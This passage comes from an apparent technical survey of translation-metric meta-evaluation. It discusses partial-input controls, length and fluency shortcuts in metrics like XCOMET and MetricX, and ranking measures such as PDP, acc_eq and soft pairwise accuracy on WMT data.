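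Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a real dataset, SNLI, which is popular for inference. A model given only the hypothesis got 70.1% of the answers right. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the extra word let the model solve about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For example, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradicts". The most similar training examples included several in which children smiled at a camera in the premise and cried in the hypothesis.

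Guessing a smile from the word "camera" is not the skill the dataset is supposed to test, even if the word is weak evidence of one. A hypothesis-only control can't detect this kind of guessing.

Something similar could happen in translation, where a metric might give high scores to translations that are about as long as their source or contain the same numbers. These features often go with quality but aren't the same as quality. Each of the three partial-input controls that Perrella and colleagues trained takes only one text as input, so all three could rank last under a measure that heavily rewarded such a metric. Grouping by segment wouldn't remove the reward, because translations of the same sentence can differ in length and in the numbers they contain.

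*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference datasets and models, also warns that near-chance results on partial input don't guarantee clean data. A control can also rank low simply because it was too small or too poorly trained to learn the shortcut.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much a result should change someone's opinion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a ranking measure is flawed, meaning that it rewards the shortcut a control was built to use. The control has a 0.70 chance of ranking high if the measure is flawed and a 0.05 chance if it is sound.

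Out of 1,000 such measures, we would expect:

| | Flawed measures | Sound measures | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control ranks high | 210 | 35 | 0.86 |
| Control ranks low | 90 | 665 | 0.12 |

A high rank raises the probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 210/245, or 0.86. A low rank cuts it to 90/755, or 0.12.

A weak control, perhaps one whose network is too small, might have only a 0.15 chance of ranking high when the measure is flawed. It would then rank low with 255 of the 300 flawed measures and 665 of the 700 sound ones. The probability of a flaw after a low rank would be 255/920, or 0.28, barely below the initial 0.30, so the researcher would learn almost nothing. If the control can't exploit a flaw at all, such as a reward for matching numbers, a low rank wouldn't change the probability of that flaw.

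A control can rank high under a sound measure because of luck, weak competitors or real skill. If these raise the chance of a high rank under a sound measure from 0.05 to 0.30, a high rank for the original, strong control means only a 0.50 probability that the measure is flawed. A significance test, a set of human scores and a look at which errors the control detects can all help lower the 0.30.

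The table applies this to the results a researcher is most likely to see.

| Observed | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High rank, but the lead over serious metrics is not significant | No conclusion yet | More segments, other language pairs, retrained copies of the control |
| High rank, mostly from errors the control can legitimately detect | The control is less flawed than its builders assumed | Fluent mistranslations, or accuracy points alone |
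| High rank, with good human scores far ahead | Weak competitors, possibly along with a flawed measure | Stronger metrics, and the same ranking without the shortcut |
| High rank, with good human scores level or behind | A measure, or a set of human scores, that rewards a shortcut | Which serious metrics move when the shortcut is removed |
| Low rank for a strong control | Little reward for the shortcuts this control can use | Controls for other shortcuts, including those that need two texts |
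| Low rank for a weak control | Almost nothing | A larger or better-trained control |

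## Do the leading metrics use the same shortcuts as the controls?

The source-only control's high rank for Chinese to English is evidence against pooling, but not against XCOMET-Ensemble or the three other metrics that ranked above the control. Those four metrics may give translations of hard texts lower scores because they detect the individual extra errors.

Perrella and colleagues suspect that the leading metrics use the same shortcuts, because the metrics' scores closely follow the control's and tend to fall as translations get longer. Later researchers tested this more directly by changing one feature of a translation while keeping its quality the same. Some strong metrics seem to use length or fluency as a substitute for finding errors, but they can also do much that the controls can't.

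### How closely the winners follow the source-only control

The first two columns of figures below and the last column come from the pooled Chinese-to-English results that Perrella and colleagues published. The last column groups the same scores by segment. "QE" marks the versions that don't use a reference.

| Metric | Correlation with source-only control | Correlation with humans | With humans, control held fixed | With humans, grouped by segment |
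|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.44 | 0.421 |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | 0.736 | 0.647 | 0.44 | 0.380 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.44 | 0.359 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.690 | 0.625 | 0.41 | 0.373 |

All four metrics agree more closely with a program that never reads the translation than with the people they are supposed to imitate.

Perrella and colleagues themselves raise the objection that some agreement between the control and the four metrics is to be expected, because they are the same kind of neural network, with the same training objective and largely the same training data. They reply that the control receives only the source text, so whatever it has learned must be a shortcut. The similarity may explain why the metrics learned the same shortcuts as the control, but those shortcuts still don't assess the translation.

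A stronger defence is that hard texts really do get worse translations. A perfect metric would give those translations lower scores, so it would correlate with the control too. The human scores correlate with the control at 0.540, and would probably do so more strongly if they were less noisy. Two further rounds of human scores for these translations correlated with the first at 0.572 and 0.611, an average of about 0.59. If annotators' mistakes are independent from one round to the next, dividing 0.540 by the square root of 0.59 estimates the correlation without noise, which is about 0.70. XCOMET-Ensemble's 0.750 is therefore only slightly more than we would expect from a perfect metric.

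If XCOMET-Ensemble's mistakes had nothing to do with difficulty, they would lower its correlation with the control as well as with the human scores. Since it correlates at 0.650 with the human scores, it should then correlate at about 0.60 with the control (0.650 × 0.540 / 0.59). The actual correlation is 0.750, which suggests that it tends to score texts that look hard too low or texts that look easy too high. The same calculation for MetricX-23 gives 0.57, but its actual correlation is 0.690. These estimates are rough because different annotators may make some of the same mistakes.

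### What is left when the control is held fixed

A partial correlation measures how far two sets of scores still agree after removing whatever a third set predicts about each of them. Perrella and colleagues don't report one, but their figures are enough to work it out. Writing M for the metric, H for the humans and S for the source-only control, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_MH − r_MS × r_SH) / √((1 − r_MS²) × (1 − r_SH²))

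For XCOMET-Ensemble, this gives

(0.650 − 0.750 × 0.540) / √((1 − 0.750²) × (1 − 0.540²)) = 0.245 / 0.557 = 0.44

If XCOMET-Ensemble were just the control plus noise, the result would be close to zero. The metric evidently contains information about the human scores that the control doesn't.

A metric can correlate with human scores after the control is held fixed even if it cannot judge translations. Holding the control fixed removes only the difficulty that the control can predict, and a larger network may predict difficulty better. Suppose 60% of the variance in human scores lay between segments, and a metric gave every translation the average human score for its segment. Its partial correlation would be 0.66, well above XCOMET-Ensemble's. The correlations grouped by segment are better evidence that the four metrics compare translations, because a metric that ignored the translation would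 get zero there. MetricX-23-QE has the largest gap between its partial and grouped correlations (0.44 and 0.359), which may mean that it predicts some difficulty that the control misses.

The partial correlation can also understate how well a metric detects errors. If a metric finds three real errors in a hard sentence, and the control would also have predicted a low score for that sentence, the metric gets less credit for finding them.

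### The length plot

Perrella and colleagues also plotted XCOMET-Ensemble's scores against the length of each Chinese-to-English translation. Translations longer than 400 characters almost never scored above 0.9, although people had rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect.

People gave longer translations lower scores on average, so a downward slope alone is not suspicious. The lack of high scores for long translations is harder to justify. One likely explanation is the training objective, which also taught the source-only control to predict averages. If half of all long translations are perfect and the other half contain errors that the network can't detect, its best prediction is the same middling score for all of them. Using length to compensate for undetected errors in this way would make the network's predictions more accurate on average, but it would also score every perfect long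 translation too low.

We can't confirm this from the plot, because long translations differ from short ones in many other ways, such as genre. Perrella and colleagues suggest that detecting such biases may require specially built datasets.

### Changing the length but not the quality

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built two such datasets in *Penalizing Length*. The first uses professionally edited translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document, then the first two together, and so on up to five. Each step adds only correct text, so a score based on errors should stay the same.

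For the second, they had a language model rephrase translations of the same passage and kept pairs that differed in length. Two professional annotators compared each pair without being told which version was meant to be shorter. Only the 1,759 pairs that both annotators judged equal in quality stayed in the test. If length doesn't affect a metric, it should score the shorter version higher about half the time.

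The first column of results gives the range across the ten languages, on a scale from 0 to 100. MetricX-24 QE is the successor to MetricX-23-QE, and xCOMET-XL is a smaller relative of XCOMET-Ensemble. CometKiwi is a reference-free version of COMET. The last four are language models that mark errors in a translation.

| Metric | Points lost between one segment and five | Prefers shorter version, from English | Prefers shorter version, into English |
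|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5, prompted | 1.8–8.6 (Pro) | 40.6% (Flash) | 42.2% (Flash) |

In the first test, every metric scored the longer passages lower in every language. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24 QE deducted the equivalent of one or two minor errors for text that should have had none.

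Some of that loss could be justified, because professional translations can contain errors too. If one added segment in five contained a minor error that the editors had missed, the correct score would fall by about 3 points. That would explain much of the smallest drop for MetricX-24 QE, but not the drop of 8.0 or the 13.5 for Qwen3-8B.

The prompted models complicate the idea that metrics learn this shortcut from human scores, because nobody trained them to predict such scores, yet they lost points too. They may have lost points because they mark errors that aren't there. A model that wrongly marks one sentence in ten will mark more errors in a longer text, even if it hasn't learned any link between length and quality.

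For MetricX-24 QE, Zhang and colleagues have better evidence of a learned shortcut. In the human-scored data they examined, the share of perfect translations shrank as texts got longer, and the metric's predictions followed the same pattern. They trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied the result by the length, which reduced the bias in passages of more than three segments. The original metric's score also changed less as the passage grew when they planted a major error in the first segment, but a minor error made little difference. This is consistent with the network relying on length mainly when it detects no serious error.

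The retrained version scored within 1.5 points of the original on two standard ranking measures, one for whole systems and one for pairs of translations. The original's tendency to penalise length therefore had little effect on its results by those measures. It might matter more in a pooled ranking, and including both versions in such a ranking would show how much of the original's correlation comes from length.

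The second test's results are less uniform. With 844 pairs from English and 915 into English, chance could easily move each average by 3 points. The clear results are that MetricX-24 QE tends to score shorter versions higher from English, CometKiwi tends to do so into English, and Gemini tends to score longer versions higher in both directions. Grouping by segment would not remove any of these tendencies.

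Larger networks don't seem to solve the problem. On translations from English, the three sizes of MetricX-24 rated the shorter version better 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time, with the largest network last. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show no sign of improvement with size.

### Metrics on unfamiliar subjects

A metric that relies on regularities in WMT's data should do worse on texts that lack them. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested this with biomedical abstracts. Expert linguists made about 25,000 MQM judgments of output from 21 translation systems in 11 language pairs.

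Correlations from two test sets are hard to compare directly, since one set may have better translations or more ties. Here, 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% of WMT's. Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared each metric with the average of three simple overlap metrics, including BLEU, on the same data. On biomedical text, metrics trained on human scores beat this average by much less than they did on WMT's text, and sometimes fell below it. Metrics that used a pretrained network without training it on human scores showed no such drop.

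Adding biomedical judgments to COMET's training raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000. Making the underlying language model better at biomedical text did not help COMET, but it did help BERTScore, which uses the same model to compare words without any training on human scores. These results suggest that COMET's weakness comes from its training on WMT's human scores.

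COMET's drop could have a cause other than shortcuts. The mistakes that matter in a medical abstract may differ from those in news, and a metric has to learn them from examples. The 6,000 new judgments could have taught COMET to recognise those mistakes, or which kinds of abstract get low scores. A source-only control trained on the same judgments would help to separate the two. Despite the drop, COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical data, so what it had learned from WMT was still useful there.

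### Fluent text that doesn't match the source

The translation-only control can't detect when a fluent translation is unrelated to its source. A metric that also uses the source should detect this easily. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge set, CoDrift, that tests this. Each of its 3,326 translations, in three language pairs, starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent but irrelevant text. Its builders used language models to write the continuations, varying their length and closeness to the topic.

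Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores, though their summary gives no failure rates. The metrics could be mostly measuring fluency, as the control does. But the opening of each translation is correct, so a metric might instead detect the irrelevant part and give it too little weight.

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) had metrics score Chinese text paired with an empty source and an empty reference, where any output is wrong. One metric, mr7.2.1, gave its lowest score to every text. Two others, Polycand-2 and UvA-MT, gave higher scores to longer texts, and scored some full segments near the middle of their range for real translations. There were only ten texts of each length, so these results suggest a problem but don't measure it precisely.

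UvA-MT also gave the almost entirely nonsensical output of a barely trained translation system about the same scores as the output of WMT's good systems. The metric uses the probability that a language model assigns to a translation, and it is not trained on human scores. Knowles and colleagues note that barely trained systems tend to repeat themselves, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict, which may explain the high scores. If so, the metric did not get this shortcut from imitating human scores.

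Another challenge set described by Lavie and colleagues, GAMBIT+, changes only grammatical gender. The source mentions someone's occupation without giving their gender, and one translation makes the person a man and the other a woman. The difference in scores was statistically significant for all ten metrics tested. The average gap, as a share of the score, ranged from under 4% for the Polycand metrics to over 100% for UvA-MT. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. The source-only control must give both versions the same score, since they have the same source.

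Other results are more favourable to the leading metrics. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested CometKiwi on 1,850 pairs of English-to-Greek translations, each with one correct translation and one containing a planted error. CometKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 1,748 pairs (94%). It did so in every pair with an unsupported addition and in about 99% of those with hallucinated content, a missing part or a wrong negation. Its weakest category was dates and times, at 72%. The source-only control would have tied every pair, and the translation-only control could not have reliably recognised a fluent mistranslation, so CometKiwi must be comparing the translation with the source to a considerable extent.

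This is compatible with CoDrift, because preferring the correct translation is easier than giving the wrong one a low score. CometKiwi's scores run roughly from 0 to 1, and half of its margins in the Greek test were 0.044 or less. With a gap that small, a wrong translation of an easy sentence can outscore a correct translation of a hard one.

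## Can controls decide between rival ranking measures?

In the earlier examples, controls exposed faults in existing ranking measures. Dilanni and Deutsch use controls to argue for a new measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). Nobody knows the true order of the metrics, but the controls should clearly rank low, so Dilanni and Deutsch check which measure ranks them low.

This is a tempting way to settle the matter, and it works better for rejecting measures than for choosing one.

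### One correlation over many differences

PDP takes three steps:

1. For every two translations of the same segment, subtract one human score from the other, and do the same with the metric's scores.
2. Repeat this with the two translations swapped, so that the result doesn't depend on which system comes first.
3. Put the differences from all segments together and compute a single Pearson correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones.

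Swapping makes the differences average zero, which simplifies the formula. Writing m for a metric difference and h for the matching human difference,

PDP = sum of (m × h) / √(sum of m² × sum of h²)

When every segment has the same number of translations, this is equivalent to subtracting each segment's average from its scores and pooling the remainders. PDP therefore drops the between-segment covariance, which let the source-only control do so well.

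Grouping by segment also drops it but weights every segment equally, while PDP gives more weight to segments with large differences. Suppose a test set has two segments with two translations each. In segment A, one translation is perfect and the other loses 0.1 points for a misplaced comma. In segment B, one is perfect and the other loses 5 points for reversing the meaning. One metric detects only the misplaced comma, the other detects only the reversed meaning, and each scores the worse translation higher in the segment whose error it misses.

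| | Human difference | Metric that notices the comma | Metric that notices the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Segment B | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| **Pearson grouped by segment** | | 0 | 0 |
| **acc_eq** | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **PDP** | | −0.69 | 0.69 |

For the last metric, PDP is (5 − 0.1) / √(2 × 25.01), or 0.69. The two older measures can't distinguish between these metrics, although almost anyone would choose the second.

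PDP gives large differences more weight, but Dilanni and Deutsch note that it assumes annotators spread their scores equally widely. If one annotator marks twice as many errors as the others, the segments that annotator scored will have more influence on the ranking.

### Where the controls end up

The source-only and reference-only controls always get a PDP of zero, just as they do under grouping by segment. That leaves the translation-only control, which had these positions among 26 metrics on the WMT 2024 data:

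| | Pooled Pearson | Pearson grouped by segment | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 10th | 11th | 6th | 16th |
| Japanese to Chinese | 19th | 22nd | 12th | 21st |
| English to Spanish | 8th | 11th | 10th | 7th |

Dilanni and Deutsch emphasise the German result. The control scores 0.517 under acc_eq, not far behind the winner's 0.542, but only 0.223 under PDP, about half the winner's 0.443. Its exact rank under PDP matters less, since the metric just below it scores 0.222.

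For Spanish, PDP ranks the control higher than any other measure does. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this change less reliable because many of the Spanish translations got perfect human scores and therefore tied. The ties left all 26 metrics with almost the same acc_eq, so tiny differences decide the order.

That is a good reason to distrust the control's 10th place under acc_eq, but a weaker reason to distrust its 7th place under PDP, where it scores 0.229 in a range from −0.011 to 0.285. The Spanish translations may have differed mainly in fluency, in which case its rank would be justified.

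Dilanni and Deutsch write that PDP "properly ranks" the controls and "consistently outperforms" other segment-level measures. The table supports these claims on two of three language pairs when PDP is compared with acc_eq, but only on German when it is compared with Pearson grouped by segment, which Perrella and colleagues had already recommended. The control's average position is 14.7 under both PDP and this older method, so the control's position alone gives no reason to prefer PDP.

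### Perfect detectors of a single error

The single-error-type controls help to explain why the translation-only control falls on German. There are 23 of these perfect detectors, one for each category of error that annotators marked, and these six show the pattern:

| Category detected | Errors marked | Average points | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 0.646 | 0.600 |
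| Unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.81 | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 | 0.038 |
| Grammar | 1,052 | 1.99 | 0.513 | 0.265 |
| Omission | 187 | 4.10 | 0.450 | 0.320 |
| Non-translation (too garbled to analyse) | 39 | 25.00 | 0.431 | 0.459 |

A metric that tied every pair would have an acc_eq of 0.429, so a perfect detector of garbled translations gets almost no credit under acc_eq. A perfect punctuation detector ranks third of the 23 under the same measure. When two translations are otherwise equally good, humans may rate one higher because of a comma worth a tenth of a point, and acc_eq counts that pair as much as any other. Under PDP, the punctuation detector drops to 15th and the detector of garbled text rises to second.

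Dilanni and Deutsch summarise this with Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. Across the categories, both measures closely follow the total number of points at stake (0.90 for acc_eq and 0.88 for PDP). But acc_eq follows the number of errors more closely (0.66 to 0.40), while PDP follows their average severity more closely (0.74 to 0.30). They suggest that the translation-only control does well under acc_eq because it finds many fluency errors, and badly under PDP because those errors carry few points.

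This is a convincing explanation, but much of PDP's preference for severe errors follows from its formula. PDP multiplies differences together, so a 25-point error contributes 625 times as much to the variance as a 1-point error. The square-root rule for these controls roughly holds for PDP too, but with the variance within segments. The 39 garbled translations have about 3.5% of all error points, but a PDP of 0.459 implies that they supply about a fifth of that variance (0.459² is 0.21).

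The points are partly a convention. Annotators decide whether a punctuation error is minor, and the MQM formula then deducts 0.1 points for it. If WMT had set the deduction at a full point, the punctuation detector would have done better under PDP. The 0.74 therefore shows that PDP reflects the severities in the scoring scheme, which is useful if one trusts the scheme.

Dilanni and Deutsch also state a reasonable preference for measures that rank metrics focused on accuracy above those focused on fluency, because fluency errors often leave the meaning intact. Shayegh and colleagues, however, argue that WMT's standard comparison of whole systems already leans towards accuracy. When they built artificial translation systems to balance accuracy and fluency, the order of two strong metrics reversed. CometKiwi was significantly better than their own version of MetricX under the original setup,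 but worse under the balanced one. Someone who shares their concern might not want the translation-only control ranked as low as possible.

### Damaging a perfect metric

Another test starts from a metric that can't be wrong, namely a copy of the human scores. Dilanni and Deutsch damaged this copy by increasing amounts and recorded how much of its score it lost under each measure:

loss = (perfect copy − damaged copy) / (perfect copy − random guesses)

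A loss of 0 means that the damage made no difference. A loss of 1 means that the copy did no better than scores drawn at random from the human ones. They tried four kinds of damage:

| Damage | Measures with larger losses | Measures with smaller losses |
|---|---|---|
| A random amount added to every score | Grouped Pearson, acc_eq | Pooled Pearson, PDP |
| One score replaced by an extreme value | Pooled Pearson, PDP | Grouped Pearson, acc_eq |
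| The same amount added to all of one system's scores | Grouped Pearson, acc_eq | Pooled Pearson, PDP |
| A random amount for each segment, added to all its scores | Pooled Pearson | The other three, with no loss |

The last row follows from the definitions, because adding the same amount to the score of every translation of a segment can't change the differences between those scores. The second row is PDP's main weakness. Dilanni and Deutsch think it matters less than random noise, since researchers can find extreme scores by inspection and clip them. But the 25-point scores for garbled translations are extreme and correct, so clipping them would also discard information about quality.

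The first row is hard to interpret. Suppose human scores within a segment have a standard deviation of 4 points, and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. PDP falls by only 3%, from 1 to √(16/17), or 0.97, but the damaged copy will often misorder translations that are one point apart. Such a small loss could mean that the measure is robust to unavoidable noise in the scores, or that it is insensitive to a metric that has become worse. To distinguish between these, we would need to compare the loss with how much the measure varies from one sample of segments to another.

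### Repeat human ratings

Dilanni and Deutsch also use the two further rounds of human scores for WMT's 2023 translations to compare the measures, on the assumption that people judge translations better than metrics do. For English to German, with 34 evaluators in total, they ranked as follows:

| | Pooled Pearson | Pearson grouped by segment | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round of human scores | 4th | 9th | 5th | 1st |
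| Third round of human scores | 1st | 15th | 8th | 2nd |

This is better evidence for PDP than the position of the translation-only control, because it separates PDP from grouped Pearson as well as from acc_eq. The difference may arise because annotators mostly agree about serious errors and disagree about small ones. Grouping by segment can turn a disagreement over a comma into a correlation of zero for the whole segment, but the same disagreement barely affects PDP.

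PDP does less well on Chinese-to-English. The second round of human scores ranks 7th under acc_eq and 5th under PDP, but 4th under grouped Pearson. XCOMET-Ensemble comes first under both acc_eq and PDP. If a sound measure must put human annotators at the top, PDP fails on this language pair, though it passes on the other.

Perhaps a good ranking measure doesn't have to place human evaluators above metrics. Proietti and colleagues entered human evaluators in seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 and found that metrics often ranked level with them or higher. They didn't allow human evaluators to share annotators. For English to German in 2020, where six people had produced three scores per translation, they split the six into three groups, chosen so that the groups had scored as many of the same segments as possible. That left 681 segments. Dilanni and Deutsch don't mention a similar precaution,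 so shared annotators may have helped the human scores in their ranking.

Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that metrics are now as good as human annotators, because a metric can outrank an annotator by matching the habits of the people whose scores serve as the ground truth. They mention one metric whose developers achieved exceptionally high agreement by optimising directly for it.

They also use flawed controls, which turn out to be very helpful here. The 2024 English-to-Spanish data has two sets of human scores, one from MQM and one from ESA. Either set can serve as the truth while the other competes. These are the acc_eq results in percent:

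| | MQM scores as truth | ESA scores as truth |
|---|---|---|
| Competing human scores | 63.8 (ESA) | 34.6 (MQM) |
| Translation-only control | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Source-only control | 61.0 | 15.4 |

The translation-only control beats the human scores in both columns, by a wide margin in the second. The source-only control helps explain that margin. Its result is the share of pairs tied in the ground truth, which is 61% for MQM and 15% for ESA. The MQM annotators therefore ranked only 39% of pairs. Even if they ordered all of those correctly and shared every ESA tie, they could reach only 54%. The translation-only control's 50.2% was close to that maximum, so the result has more to do with ties than with anyone's judgment.

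Ties can't explain the whole pattern, though. They are rare in comparisons of whole translation systems, where the control ranked level with the ESA annotators (78.5% to 80.1%). The control also did well under PDP on the Spanish translations from that year. When a control does well under three such different measures, the problem is more likely to be in the test set than in any of the measures. That supports Proietti and colleagues' suspicion that these translations were too easy to be very informative. An easy test set would also explain PDP's Spanish result better than the number of ties does.

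### When the control becomes the target

A measure should not be chosen just because it ranks a control low, since anyone can design a measure to do that. An extreme example would subtract each metric's correlation with the translation-only control from its correlation with human scores. This would rank the control last or nearly last on any data, but it might also rank some excellent metrics there, because they detect bad grammar and therefore correlate with the control.

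A less absurd version would compare metrics only with the accuracy points in the human scores and ignore fluency. This would probably push the control further down than PDP does, but it would be a worse measure of overall quality, because fluency is part of quality. There must therefore be a point below which the control's rank is too low. Nobody has worked out where that point is, and without it, the rule "lower is better" eventually rewards bad measures.

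Tuning can also happen by accident. A researcher might try several ways of weighting or clipping the differences and keep the one whose ranking looks most sensible. If the control's position varies by a few places between equally good versions, the chosen version will look better than it is.

PDP is less open to this criticism than it might be, because it has no threshold or other setting to adjust and there are reasons to want it that have nothing to do with controls, such as preserving the size of errors. Dilanni and Deutsch also report the Spanish result, which goes against them. But the translation-only control's fall on German, the low score for punctuation and the correlation with severity all come largely from the extra weight on large differences, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The repeat human ratings are more independent.

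It would be fairer to choose a measure using some controls and then test it on others, preferably with new data. One such control would give every translation the average human score of the system that produced it, calculated from other segments. It wouldn't use the text, so it couldn't measure the quality of an individual translation, but its scores would reflect which systems tend to be good.

PDP might be high for this control. If differences between systems' averages made up a hypothetical 15% of the variance within segments, the control's PDP would be about √0.15, or 0.39, enough for fourth place on the 2024 English-to-German data. This weakness also appears in actual results. Random-sysname, which gives each system an arbitrary average, had a PDP of 0.114 on the 2023 German data, ahead of eBLEU and prismSrc, presumably because it got some of the systems in the right order by luck. Grouping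 by segment has the same weakness and gave Random-sysname 0.124.

Metrics can also be tested without human scores. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, damaged translations, for example by dropping a word or swapping two words, and counted how often each metric preferred the original. Because the original is almost certainly better, a researcher could check whether PDP or acc_eq better predicts which metrics pass this test.

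However, this wouldn't settle the dispute over fluency. Dropped and swapped words usually make a sentence read badly, so the translation-only control would probably do well. Deviyani and Diaz also found that damaging a different system's translations changed the order of the metrics.

### Ranking metrics by the work they save

Gao and colleagues measure how much human scoring a metric saves instead of asking which metric is best in general. Their measure, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, comes from a method for comparing two translation systems.

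Suppose people have scored both systems on 200 segments, and a metric has scored them on those and thousands more. The simplest estimate is the average human difference on the 200 segments. Gao and colleagues correct it:

estimate = human difference on the 200 − λ × (metric difference on the 200 − metric difference on the rest)

If the metric's scores suggest that the 200 segments happened to suit system A unusually well, the correction lowers A's lead. A constant bias in the metric cancels out because it appears in both parts of the bracket. λ controls how much weight the metric gets, and the data determine its best value.

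With many unscored segments, the best λ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences for those two systems. The saving ratio is the average of r² over all pairs of systems. On the 2022 English-to-German data, the best metric, a version of MetricX, had a ratio of 0.155, and BLEU had 0.013. On average, about 169 human-scored segments with MetricX, or 197 with BLEU, would be as informative as 200 without a metric. When Gao and colleagues simulated the process on six datasets, the ratio predicted the actual savings well, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.99.

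They didn't use flawed controls to argue for their measure. They removed the sentinel metrics from their 2024 Czech-to-Ukrainian data, but Random-sysname stayed in the 2023 English-to-Chinese ranking, where it came last of 34 with a ratio of 0.001. The system-average control described above would also save nothing, because the difference between its scores for any two systems is the same on every segment.

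They compared the measures by how many pairs of metrics each could separate with statistical significance, and by how stable its ranking was with fewer segments, rather than relying on controls. Of the 2,821 pairs across the six datasets, Pearson grouped by segment separated 2,510, the saving ratio 2,461, PDP 2,420 and pooled Pearson 2,279. The rankings from pooled Pearson and PDP were often slightly more stable.

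These are useful properties, but a measure can have them and still reward the wrong things. Pooled Pearson is among the most stable measures, yet it rewards the source-only control, and more data would only make it do so more reliably. Controls can detect this kind of fault, so they are worth keeping even if they can't show which measure is best.

What counts as a fault depends on what the ranking is for. If all of a good metric's scores are multiplied by −1, the resulting metric should rank near the bottom under PDP or acc_eq. The saving ratio ignores the sign, so it correctly gives the negated metric the same rank as the original.

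## What happened when controls became regular entries in the translation competition?

All three partial-input controls competed at WMT in 2024, and two competed again in 2025. The source-only control finished at or near the bottom of both official rankings. The translation-only control came 12th of 26 metrics in 2024, ahead of BLEU and CometKiwi, but 32nd of 45 in 2025. The organisers used the same two ranking measures in both years, so a change in measures can't explain the fall.

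### Soft pairwise accuracy

In 2024, the organisers dropped Pearson correlation from the official ranking, which removed the pooled comparisons that had favoured the source-only control. Freitag and colleagues say they did this because people mostly use metrics to rank systems, or to rank several translations of one text, and seldom need a metric to reproduce a human's score. Their explanation doesn't mention the controls, so it is unclear whether the earlier findings influenced them. A year later, Lavie and colleagues credited Perrella's group with recommending grouping by segment, although acc_eq already worked that way in 2023.

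The organisers kept acc_eq for segments. For whole systems, they adopted soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares the certainty of the metric's ranking of each pair of systems with the certainty of the human ranking. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives a metric one point for ranking two systems in the same order as the humans and zero otherwise, even if the humans could barely separate them.

SPA starts with a one-sided p-value for each pair of systems, A and B. This is close to 0 if the scores clearly favour A, close to 1 if they clearly favour B, and about 0.5 if they favour neither. The organisers compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. The metric's result for the pair is

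1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

and its SPA is the average over all pairs. These four pairs are invented:

| Pair | Human p-value | Metric p-value | Ordinary accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clearly favour A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Humans lean slightly to A, metric slightly to B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Humans lean slightly to A, metric clearly favours A | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
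| Humans clearly favour A, metric clearly favours B | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the metric gets most of a point because its uncertainty matches that of the humans. In the third, it loses credit because its confidence is too high.

### The controls in 2024

The official score was the average of six results: SPA and acc_eq for each of three language pairs. XCOMET, in the table below, shared first place with two other metrics.

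| Metric | German, SPA | German, acc_eq | Spanish, SPA | Spanish, acc_eq | Chinese, SPA | Chinese, acc_eq | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.905 | 0.530 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.890 | 0.510 | 0.719 |
| **Translation-only control** | 0.822 | 0.517 | 0.785 | 0.683 | 0.610 | 0.481 | 0.650 |
| CometKiwi | 0.732 | 0.467 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.776 | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.512 | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.435 | 0.589 |
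| **Source-only control** | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.580 | 0.680 | 0.546 | 0.435 | 0.513 |

(The German and Spanish translations were from English, and the Chinese ones from Japanese.)

Dropping Pearson correlation did not push the translation-only control to the bottom. It ranked 10th at ordering the German systems, 8th for Spanish and 23rd for Chinese. Systems that write fluently may also tend to translate accurately, in which case a metric that measures fluency can put whole systems in roughly the right order. Fluency and accuracy may have been less closely linked in the Chinese data.

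The source-only control ties every pair of translations of the same text, so its results serve as a floor for acc_eq. BLEU's three segment-level results are within 0.002 of the control's, so by this measure BLEU was almost useless for choosing between translations of the same text.

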